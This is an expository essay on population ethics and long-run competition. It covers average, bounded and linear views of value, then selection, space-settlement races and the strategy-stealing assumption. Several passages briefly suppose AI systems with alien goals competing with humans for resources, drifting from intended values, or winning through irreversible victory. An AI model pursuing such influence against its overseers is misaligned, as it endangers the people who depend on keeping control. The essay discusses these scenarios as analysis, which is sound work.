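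This also affects the choice between helping people now and protecting the future. In the paper's example, we can either raise the wellbeing of ten billion people from 1 to 1.5 or make it more likely that 10¹⁷ future people will exist, each with a wellbeing of 2. The probability of survival starts at 50 per cent, and the background average is zero. The table shows how much that probability would have to rise to be as good as helping the present generation, for someone who maximises expected average wellbeing.

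| Background population | Increase in the chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000125 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.000000025 |

A critical-level utilitarian would give the same answer as in the last row. With the background of 10¹³, the future matters far more than with no background, but making the future population larger would change almost nothing, because future people already outnumber everyone else. The view is close to linear only while the background is much larger than any population we could create.

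This limit matters on a cosmic scale because past life on Earth is too small a population to keep an average utilitarian's values linear while she fills galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of an interstellar civilisation of 10³⁵ individuals, many times more than all the animals that have ever lived on Earth. Only large alien populations could keep her values linear at that scale, and nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, most are probably beyond our reach, because the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever get to.

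An average utilitarian could also count only the people in her causal future, meaning those she can affect. Tarsney and Thomas think this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction can also set people with identical values against each other. In one of their cases, an earlier agent creates a slightly miserable person instead of a neutral one, only to lower the average that a later agent will see and so influence the later agent's choice. Both agents would have preferred the later agent to make the same choice without the miserable person being created.

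Variable-value theories, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, also turn into critical-level views when the background population is large enough, and many egalitarian views turn into prioritarian ones. One exception is an egalitarian view that gives rapidly shrinking weight to better-off people. On this view, adding a single excellent life to a large background population can do harm that no number of even better lives would make up for.

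Anyone who could change the background population could also change which outcomes average utilitarians prefer. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send proof to the average utilitarians of the Milky Way. Average welfare across the two galaxies then stays near zero whatever the Milky Way's inhabitants do, so they start to act like total utilitarians. This would achieve little if the universe already had a much larger population beyond the reach of both galaxies.

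### Ceilings on value

Whether a bounded view is satiable depends on what the bound applies to. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, gives the simple example of bounded total utilitarianism, in which value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's Forethought essay on near-best futures explains why such a view may be linear in practice. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, so it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. In that case humanity can change the total by only a tiny fraction, and any smooth curve is approximately straight over a small enough range.

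The satiable formula W/(1+W), where W is the total wellbeing of the universe, is almost linear in humanity's wellbeing when the rest of the universe already contains a lot. If the rest of the universe is empty, humanity's first unit of wellbeing adds 0.5 to the value of the world, and its second adds only 0.17. If the rest of the universe already contains 999 units, each of humanity's first two units adds about a millionth, and the second adds 99.8 per cent as much as the first. The small size of both amounts doesn't affect a choice between one unit and two, so someone who holds this view will accept almost the same gambles as someone with a linear view.

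On bounded views, distant aliens can affect how much we value our own future. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a general problem for such views, since it seems absurd that the quality of ancient or alien societies could bear on what it is best to do today. The argument also fails if the universe is nearly empty, because humanity could then account for much of the total value and come close to the upper bound.

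A moral view could make humanity satiable whatever aliens do by capping the value of the difference humanity makes. The cap would have to be fairly low, because with a high enough cap the view would still be nearly linear for anything we could achieve. Even then, Forethought sees serious problems, including that such a view can favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects.

Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. A steady policy adds 10 units in both cases, for a total of 10 or 20. A variable policy adds 21 units in the first case and 1 in the second, for a total of 21 or 11. An even chance of 11 or 21 is clearly better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But if we apply the satiable formula to humanity's contribution alone, the steady policy scores 0.91 and the variable one averages 0.73.

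Another problem is how to combine good and bad things. If the view applies the bounded function to each separately, a tiny proportion of bad can outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling for good things, and bad things count symmetrically. If a civilisation around all 10²² stars of the affectable universe then devotes one star's worth of resources to bad ends, it achieves no more than about half the possible value. The good is as close to its ceiling as it could be, but the bad is already at least halfway to its own limit. Someone with this view would soon have enough good things, but would still want enough control over every star to stop anything bad from happening there.

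If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the function, small amounts of bad do little harm. But a future in which a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancel a much larger number of galaxies of good things would be no better than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future. Forethought finds it strange that such a small change could make so much difference.

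It is also hard to believe in a limit to how bad things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. Suppose a new technology would either make this future ten times as large or end it painlessly before it began. The paper calls it at least fairly plausible that we should use the technology only if the chance of the painless ending is above about 90 per cent. A linear view of suffering implies the same threshold.

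If a view sets a low ceiling on good but no floor on bad, and common-sense utopia is near that ceiling, then the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of the worst future could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which is a disturbing implication. Forethought concludes that only a narrow and rather implausible group of easily satisfied views is left. These arguments are less damaging to someone who just has satiable preferences and does not claim they form a coherent theory of value.

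Forethought imagines someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling. She gives one-third of her credence to a linear view and two-thirds to bounded views on which common-sense utopia is 80 per cent as good as the best feasible future. If every view scores extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, common-sense utopia gets an average score of 0.53. She would therefore want at least a 54 per cent chance of the best future before giving up common-sense utopia.

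But under this way of scoring, the linear view's influence depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight by a factor of more than a billion in choices about outcomes of a familiar size. Forethought thinks this is absurd and suggests that in choices between outcomes better than extinction, unbounded views should, if anything, have more influence than bounded ones. If so, a person with only modest credence in a linear view might often act as if she were sure of it.

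### Fanaticism

Linear views can seem fanatical because they favour long shots, such as the one-in-10²² gamble that troubles MacAskill. Forethought also gives a less extreme gamble, with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future. On a linear view, this gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

The problem gets worse if there is no limit to the possible prizes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third, and so on. There are infinitely many possible results, and each adds one unit to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected prize is infinite. Someone who is linear in units should therefore give up any finite amount to play once. Mogensen mentioned a related reason to think value is bounded. Bounded value follows from the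 usual axioms of rational choice under risk when they are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

If the affectable universe limits what anyone can win, nobody can offer the St Petersburg game with its unbounded payoffs, and a view could be linear over all the resources we can reach without being linear over unlimited amounts. This avoids the paradox, but the 0.001 per cent gamble remains a problem because it needs only the galaxies we know about.

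Another reply separates what is better from what we ought to choose. Forethought notes that someone could hold a linear view of value and accept a rule against fanatical gambles, perhaps because she thinks it is wrong to take such risks with other people's lives. She would still value each galaxy as much as the last, but would turn down some gambles with a small chance of winning many more. Whether this caution leaves her with fewer resources over many rounds of investment is a separate question.

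Bounded views avoid fanaticism about good outcomes, but they have the difficulties with aliens and suffering described above. MacAskill finds both kinds of view problematic, and he developed the saturation view partly as another way to avoid fanaticism. He does not claim that it is better than the total view.

### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, comparing worlds by their total wellbeing stops working. A world of infinitely many people with a wellbeing of 2 has the same infinite total as a world of infinitely many people with a wellbeing of 1, although the first seems better. If a world also has infinitely many people with a wellbeing of −1, its total is undefined. A total utilitarian who took this literally would have no reason to want another galaxy, because it could not change the total.

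The usual way to compare two infinite worlds is to add up the differences in each person's wellbeing, counting anyone who does not exist in one of them as having a wellbeing of zero there. If we can affect only a finite number of people, this sum is finite, and a second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians in an infinite world should adopt a critical-level view for their finite part of it, with the average wellbeing of the whole world as the critical level. This requires defining an average for infinitely many people. One proposal is to use the number that the average approaches over larger and larger regions of space and time, if that number is the same wherever we start.

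The saturation view has more trouble with infinite universes. As one of MacAskill's readers pointed out, a sufficiently varied infinite universe would already contain every possible kind of experience infinitely many times. Every kind would already be saturated, so nothing we did could add value.

The possibility of infinite value could also change what total utilitarians try to do. Forethought mentions that they might aim to maximise the probability of producing it. Galaxies would then be useful only for raising that probability, for example by supporting physics research, and there is no reason to think that a second galaxy would raise it as much as the first. These utilitarians would still be insatiable, but their moral view would no longer imply that value is linear in resources.

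### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion is the best-known objection to total utilitarianism. The total view implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Forethought also describes a "very repugnant" version, in which a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives barely worth living.

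These are comparisons between possible populations, and a total utilitarian with limited resources need not create either kind of crowded world. In the example with f(r) = √r − 1, a life with a wellbeing of 0.1 requires 1.21 units. Using 40,000 units for such lives would support about 33,000 people with a total wellbeing of about 3,300, a third of the total for 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 1. People who find the conclusion repugnant may still dislike the example, since a total utilitarian would choose those 10,000 people over 100 people with a wellbeing of 19.

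A moral view can reject the repugnant conclusion and still be linear in resources. A positive critical level achieves this, because adding lives barely worth living then makes the world worse, while value remains proportional to resources. Average utilitarianism also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Tarsney and Thomas show that a similar conclusion returns when there is a large background population. If the background average is zero, adding enough people with lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of people with excellent lives. If the background average is negative, average utilitarians can prefer to add people whose lives are not worth living, because those lives are less bad than the average.

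## The view that aggregative values compete as well as any others

A total utilitarian always has a use for more resources, but this does not show that she can win them. She eventually has to use what she gathers to create happy lives. Several writers think that she can wait until the competition is over to do this, so a rival who doesn't have to create happy lives is not certain to outgrow her.

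### Selection for patience

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early case for this view in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He compared two routes to a good future. Mostly selfish people might bargain with one another and build a world that suits them, or altruists might use their influence to make the world good. Relying on altruists looks naive if natural selection gradually eliminates altruism, so he asked which traits selection favours.

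He began by observing that people with very different aims need the same resources. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spends everything on making people happy today, his descendants will take the rest of the universe unopposed. By her own standards, she does better to survive, gather resources and defend them, or to join with others to stop him from expanding. She will therefore behave much as he does while there are still resources to gather, and selection cannot favour his selfishness if it doesn't change what he does.

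The animals that multiply are mostly not altruists, which seems to contradict this view. Christiano blames poor planning and poor copying. Animals rarely plan their actions around a distant goal, so a species spreads only if its members have immediate drives that lead them to breed and feed. Human organisations are somewhat similar, in that those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

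Values pass poorly from parents to children because parents cannot choose what their children value. A charitable foundation has the same problem, since it can grow only by hiring, and its real aims drift toward those of the people it can hire. If each generation of staff kept 90 per cent of what was distinctive about the founder's aims, about 35 per cent would remain after ten generations and 0.5 per cent after fifty.

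Machine intelligence might remove both limits. Agents that plan well and pass on their values exactly could expand as a means to any goal, so selection would no longer favor some goals about the far future over others. It would still work against people who do not care about the far future. Christiano wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who want to influence later generations may have more children or use their political power to shape institutions that will outlast them. A later section covers the formal results on selection for patience.

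The last step of the argument concerns what people want for the far future, setting aside what they want for themselves in the near term. Christiano called this an empirical question that he was not well equipped to answer, and he based his impressions mostly on academics and intellectuals. He thought that people become more public-spirited when they consider distant times, and that few would want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. He also regarded their partiality as "only a modest distortion of aggregative values". For example, a total utilitarian would still value a galaxy that a nationalist had filled with happy compatriots, because the people in it would be happy. Christiano expected that, by his own values, a bargain between everyone's long-term values would be worse than following his values alone, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of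 1,000.

This step is the weakest, because patience and insatiability are different traits. Someone can care a lot about the year one million and want only that a common-sense utopia still exists around the sun. She would save and plan as carefully as anyone to protect it, but would want distant galaxies only for its defence. If most patient people are like her, selection for patience will preserve human values without making them aggregative.

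### How much value 1 per cent could produce

Christiano also thought that altruists would create most of the future's value even with only 1 per cent of the resources. Self-interested people may build a good world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. Most resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Self-interest would not lead such a population to change itself.

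The claim depends on how much more value altruists would get from each unit of resources. If they get k times as much as everyone else, their 1 per cent of resources produces k/(k + 99) of the total value. That is 9 per cent if k is 10, just over half if k is 100, and 91 per cent if k is 1,000. A hundredfold advantage is easy to believe if everyone else would fill the galaxy with unfeeling machines, but much harder to believe if they would fill it with contented people who hold nationalist values.

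This makes the claim hard to reconcile with Christiano's factor of 10. If the future achieves a tenth of what it would under his values, and altruists with 1 per cent of the resources contribute one-hundredth, then other people must contribute nine-tenths of the value achieved. The claim about the 1 per cent applies when everyone else is selfish or wants things almost unrelated to happiness, but not when most people's long-term values are close to the altruists'.

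Christiano's answer, which he said he gave from his own "roughly aggregative values", also depends on a moral view. Someone with satiable values might think that altruists could add almost nothing to a common-sense utopia of selfish people.

### Expanding first and producing happiness later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, had applied the idea of waiting to space settlement a few months earlier, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at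 nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start producing welfare.

Both civilisations would use self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build more probes from local material and send them on. Such a probe needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a large library of technical knowledge, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Shulman estimated that instructions to produce welfare at the end would add perhaps one part in a billion to this data. They could be as short as an order to obey later messages from home. The data store is a small part of the probe, which also carries engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment, so the extra instructions might slow the journey by only a trillionth.

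The Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the Locusts travel 10,000,000,000. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late after a journey of ten billion years. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite damage would matter far more, and a Eudaimonian probe that left a week before its rival would stay ahead all the way.

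The race for territory ends long before such a small handicap matters, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than we could follow. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. If territory were endless, the handicap would grow to a trillion light-years over a trillion trillion light-years, and the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take almost everything.

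Shulman's argument also requires the probes to keep their instructions intact through many generations of copying. Living things accumulate mutations, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two of them are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Designers can make errors rarer by adding more copies or using better error-correcting codes.

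At first, both civilisations would burn resources for speed whenever this helped them claim more than they used. As the reachable universe filled up, the Locusts would keep burning resources, taking whole solar systems apart for a tiny chance of getting another probe to the frontier. The Eudaimonians would stop once extra speed gained them too little, and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached. Shulman thought that if they held half the reachable universe and wasted none of it, the result could be half as good as if they had held it all.

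In a comment on the post, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that settlers who compete hard at first and save what they hold later can keep a large fraction of the unburned resources. But they need control of a large fraction of the frontier at the start, and a lot of foresight and self-control. Self-control may be easier for a probe than for a person, since its designers can program it to be patient. The need for a large initial share is a more serious problem, because Shulman's argument explains how the Eudaimonians could keep their position but not how they could improve it.

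### The physics of the race

Sandberg later calculated how much mass such a race would consume. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest, without losses, into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half the mass in probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed, with a tenth at 99.5 per cent, and with a hundredth at 99.995 per cent. Each further gain in speed is smaller and leaves less mass for probes.

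Settling the reachable universe would still take only a tiny fraction of the resources it would gain. On Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could launch more than 5,000 tonnes of probe toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96 per cent of light speed. A probe carrying a 500-tonne payload and an ideal rocket to stop it would have a mass of about 3,600 tonnes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) likewise found that a star-spanning civilisation could start to settle the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources.

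Collisions with dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Sandberg considered a speed so high that even the faint background radiation of space would become a hazard. To reach that speed, a civilisation would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as it would need for 87 per cent of light speed. That region would contain about 100 million times as much material, but this is still a negligible part of a universe with 10²² stars. Sandberg concluded that the evidence does not support the view that large-scale settlement must waste significant resources.

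His results are less favourable to Shulman's even split. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send probes to the same stars slightly faster and claim them all. A civilisation with 45 per cent of the starting resources might end up with nothing. The advantage shrinks when both groups reach the practical speed limit, because each arrival then depends partly on luck and on how many probes each side can send. A total utilitarian with a small initial share has good reason to hope for such a limit, launch secretly, or reach an agreement before anyone sets out.

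She also has to keep her galaxies after she stops expanding. Sandberg assumes she can, because a defender who can turn matter into energy could destroy her resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing. This deters an invader who wants resources, but not one who mainly wants to stop her from using them.

### Copying a rival's strategy

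Christiano named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay published on 16 September 2019. He considered a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and AI systems with alien goals control the rest. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. The humans' influence must also be flexible, meaning that they can decide later how to use it. "Stealing" here means copying. For example, if an AI earns money by trading shares, another AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its human owners.

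Sandberg gives an example of a strategy that anyone could copy. One group holds 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and launches directly for a destination 200 light-years away, travelling at 83 per cent of light speed and arriving after 240 years. A poorer group launching directly would reach only 55 per cent of light speed and take 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars to launch faster, it arrives after 214 years. The richer group made a mistake, since it could have gathered resources first too. The faster route is the same whether a group plans to build happy cities or more probes at the destination.

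*Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the assumption some mathematical support. In these games, players divide a fixed total of one. The games are symmetric, so a player's result depends on what everyone does and not on who she is. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can expect at least that fraction of the total if it knows its opponents' strategy.

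For example, suppose 99 per cent of the players want to limit the other 1 per cent to a proportional share. They split into 99 groups, each as large as the 1 per cent, and each group independently plays the same strategy as the 1 per cent. By symmetry, all hundred groups have the same expected share, so the 1 per cent can expect no more than one-hundredth of the total. The 99 groups need no more coordination than the 1 per cent do, because only players in the same group have to act together.

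Linear values fit this mathematics better than satiable ones, because a total utilitarian who is guaranteed a share of the resources is guaranteed about the same share of the value she could get from all of them. Someone with satiable values may be able to copy the same strategy but not want to. In Christiano's example, AI systems with 1 per cent of the resources devote everything to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI systems could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. A total utilitarian can also devote everything to influencing the future without giving up anything she values, provided that resources will produce at least as much happiness later as they would now.

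Risk has a similar effect, since agents with linear values accept bets that satiable agents refuse. Suppose a hundred agents have 9 units each, and each takes an independent bet with an even chance of ending up with 99 units or nothing. Together they can expect to have 4,950 units instead of 900. To copy a rival who takes such bets, satiable agents would have to act against their own values.

Taylor's theorem does not help a small group, however. In some symmetric games, a majority can take almost everything. Suppose the prize goes to the players who choose the most popular of 100 options. A majority can secretly agree on one at random, which leaves outsiders only a 1 per cent chance of guessing it. Christiano similarly argues that in politics and business, people often prefer to cooperate with others who share their values, which favours common values over rare ones. Total utilitarians are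 probably a minority, so although they can copy a rival's investments and spacecraft, they cannot count on copying its alliances.

Even large majorities cannot always expect a proportional share. A reader of Taylor's post found games in which a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can guarantee itself only half the total. Christiano does not think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, but he regards it as a good enough approximation to start from. The next section covers the ways it can fail.

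### Doubts about drift and efficiency

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on these questions, replied that Christiano's 2013 post left several assumptions unstated. Humans would have to build agents with stable values before evolution had gone much further, and give them the altruistic values that people still had. These agents would also have to beat, or at least survive alongside, rivals that planned poorly and let their values drift.

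Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He put the chance of people handling it well at between 50 and 90 per cent. He was more confident about the competition itself, because a rival that cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run. He thought such a rival could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

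Wei Dai was not convinced, because many AI researchers preferred to build what he called "heuristic soup", or systems made of many useful habits with no clearly defined goal. An agent with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among such systems, even if it could have lasted as the sole ruler of the world. The AI systems that companies have built since 2013 are closer to heuristic soup than to Christiano's ideal planner, since training shapes their behaviour and nobody specifies their values as an exact goal.

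Losing a trillionth of a probe's speed hardly matters, but keeping values stable might be a much larger handicap in a growing economy. If one half of the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1.9 per cent, the slower half's share falls to 27 per cent after a thousand years. Shulman's calculation covers only the burden of carrying instructions that nobody needs to change. Agents that have to keep redesigning themselves to stay competitive also have to check that each new design will pursue the old goals, while a rival that does not care what its successors want can skip these checks.

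In 2019, Wei Dai raised a similar doubt about the strategy-stealing assumption. He argued that people misunderstand their own long-term interests, so an AI that respects their wishes may act on their mistakes. It might also be unable to copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answered that the AI's owners need not approve the details, since they could ask it to make money and ensure that they remain in control of the profits. This meets the objection if the AI knows what staying in control means, but it does not help people who never give such an instruction. Christiano himself worried that some people would hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

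### Fanatics and hesitant altruists

Even if selection favours people who care about the far future, some of those people may want terrible things. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, develops this objection with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If a group has a share x of the population and spreads at rate f, while the average rate in the population is f̄, then

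dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A group's share of the population rises when it spreads faster than average and falls when it spreads more slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of people have long-term values close to Christiano's and grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, which might be a year or a decade. Everyone else cares only about the short term and grows by a factor of 1. Christiano's allies then make up 10 per cent of the population after five steps and 60 per cent after ten. If their factor were 1.1, they would need about 17 steps to reach 5 per cent, though Crawford puts it at seven steps.

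Crawford then adds fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists or political extremists, who also care strongly about the future. They start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The equation gives the following shares.

| Step | Christiano's allies | Fanatics | Short-term majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
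| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

The allies' share grows at first because nearly everyone else spreads more slowly. Once the fanatics are numerous, the average rate rises above the allies' rate of 1.5 and their share starts to fall.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever, and gives another example in which steady growth wins. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent of the population each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, with a rate of 0.8 the rest of the time. Christiano's allies start with 5 per cent and always spread at 1.5. Some fanatical group grows faster than the allies at every step, yet after ten steps the allies have about 92 per cent of the population.

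The important question is therefore which group spreads fastest on average over a long time. Impartial concern for others may have wider appeal than fanaticism, and altruists may be better at using new technology. Crawford replies that fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of fear, as Nazism did in the 1930s, and that fanatics may hesitate less to use technology in radical ways. They may also be more willing to seize power by force, which could give even a small group a lot of influence. Altruists, however, may form more accurate beliefs and compromise more easily.

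This objection does little to weaken Christiano's claim that selection favours patience, since Crawford's fanatics succeed partly because they care about the future. It is a stronger objection to his hope that patient people will mostly have generous values. The objection also assumes that groups grow by winning followers. If agents could copy their values exactly, persuasion would matter less and a group's share of resources would depend more on how it invested. But reliable copying would preserve fanatical values as accurately as generous ones, so the outcome would depend heavily on who held resources when such copying became possible.

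Crawford also doubts that altruists who care about the long term would have more influence than others. Someone with only short-term aims can still change the far future, for example by reshaping institutions for her own benefit. Altruists who think about scale have more reason to fear a disaster, and they may be more aware that they could be wrong about morality or the consequences of their actions, so they may avoid radical steps that other people would take.

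Altruists who hesitate need not lose much in a slow competition, because gathering flexible resources makes sense even before they know how they should use them. They can settle their moral doubts later, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians leave welfare until the end. But they cannot catch up if someone less cautious takes permanent control while they are still deliberating. Even sole control would not guarantee success, as Crawford points out, because altruists might fail to give their AI systems the values they intended, or succeed and later find that those values were mistaken.

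## The view that growth-only values win

Total utilitarians can put off producing happiness for a very long time, but not forever, and they have to make sure their successors will still want to produce it. An agent with growth-only values has neither constraint. It can reinvest everything it earns and use up anything it owns to grow slightly faster. Pessimists think even a tiny advantage of this kind will decide who ends up with the universe, because it compounds.

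Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows 0.1 per cent a year more slowly because it spends a little on something besides growth.

| Years | Slower group's resources, as a share of the faster group's |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Spending less on other things only delays the result. With a growth gap of 0.05 per cent, the slower group falls to the same 0.005 per cent after 20,000 years. Someone with satiable values might live comfortably on that, but a total utilitarian would have lost almost everything she hoped to achieve, even if nobody had taken anything from her.

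### Selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how such a race might go among interstellar settlers. In his model, space is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis, then launches "seeds" toward other oases, and many of the seeds die on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest lineages to take over the frontier.

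The number of new colonies that a colony can found, if the oases it aims for are empty, is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is what it can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed and A is how many seeds have to set out for one to arrive. With 1,000 units of resources, a cost of one unit per seed and one survivor in a hundred, a colony founds ten others. A colony that launches as soon as it has 100 units founds only one, but founds it earlier. Its descendants keep finding empty oases, while the descendants of the colony that waited arrive to find them taken. Hanson concludes that at a stable front G falls to 1, so that on average only one of all the seeds from an oasis survives to settle another. The settlers have turned their whole surplus into speed.

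This leaves no resources for happiness. If a colony at the front set aside a tenth of its resources for pleasant lives, it would found 0.9 colonies on average instead of one. After 50 generations, its lineage would shrink to 0.5 per cent of its original size. It could make up the loss by growing longer before each launch, but then it would fall behind.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry would ignore any resource that takes too long to pay off, which might include most of a star's light. A slower wave of settlers with different values could then use what the first wave left. If it started from the same place and travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would still reach about half the volume. Hanson says his neglect of slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his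 analysis. The gap matters a great deal to a total utilitarian, who could get a lot of value from the abandoned starlight.

The model also assumes many generations of selection. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers move in short hops, whereas probes sent straight to distant galaxies would pass through only a few generations. A lineage that loses a tenth of its numbers in each generation still has 81 per cent of them after two generations.

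### Why waiting might never pay

A total utilitarian's best reply to Hanson is that they can act like the other settlers now and enjoy the gains later, but this reply fails if the competition never ends.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways competition could remove what makes life good. In the first, people copy their minds onto computers and gradually replace their own mental functions with rented modules, first for arithmetic, then for language, then for personal decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals. The eventual economy might be rich and full of intelligent systems but contain nobody who feels anything. In the second, workers are still conscious but do only drab, repetitive work.

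Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep their consciousness and their interest in things like art, play and friendship. He doubts that play and music would survive as ways to show off, like a peacock's tail, because lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and future agents might have an auditor inspect them instead. Eudaemonic agents might survive by suppressing their inclinations forever, but a total utilitarian who did this would be like the tailor in Carroll's story, who never collects his money.

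Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive without falling in number but control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would take space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

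In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. Evolution has so far given humans a jumble of habits and desires that once led to many children. A simple goal should help our descendants choose well in unfamiliar environments, where old habits fail. He expects this of artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning its approval.

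But Christiano's point that selection cannot favour one value over another if both lead to the same behaviour applies here too. Hanson says only that evolved beliefs and values should lead to roughly the same behaviour as wanting many descendants. On his argument, selection disfavours a total utilitarian if she has to work out at each step that growth serves her goal, while her rivals take this for granted, or if she ever stops growing in order to use what she has.

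According to Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, evolution requires only that reproduction rates differ and that heritable traits affect them. The first AI system that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design will meet these conditions once its line branches or a second line appears. Agents with no interest in reproduction will then have to compete with an expanding population for the same resources. Schwitzgebel does not expect the competition to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might even favour benevolence. But he suspects that any future without such competition is unstable, because one exponentially growing lineage is enough to start it.

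### How a deadline changes the arithmetic

Nothing could grow at familiar rates for 10,000 years. At 2 per cent a year, resources would increase by a factor of 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Suppose instead that the faster group grows at a rate g, the slower group at g − d, and growth stops when the faster group has multiplied its resources by M. This takes (ln M)/g years, and the slower group ends up with M^(−d/g) times as much as the faster one. The table shows the result when d is 0.1 per cent. The first value of M is roughly the ratio of the sun's output to humanity's present energy use, and the second is the number of stars in the affectable universe.

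| Total growth (M) | 2% against 1.9% a year | 20% against 19.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 22% | 86% |
| 10²² | 8% | 78% |

The slower group does much better than 0.005 per cent in every case. It does best when growth is fast, because the gap then has less time to compound. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would reach the larger limit in about 250 years, compared with 2,500 years at 2 per cent.

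The speed of light makes exponential growth impossible long before settlers reach the second limit. Bostrom notes that expansion at light speed adds resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially. Expanding at light speed adds 1 per cent a year to the volume of a settled sphere 300 light-years in radius, but only 0.1 per cent when the radius is 3,000 light-years. So Schwitzgebel is right that space will become crowded, especially near the origin. But the same limit prevents any group from continuing to outgrow another by 0.1 per cent a year just by claiming new stars.

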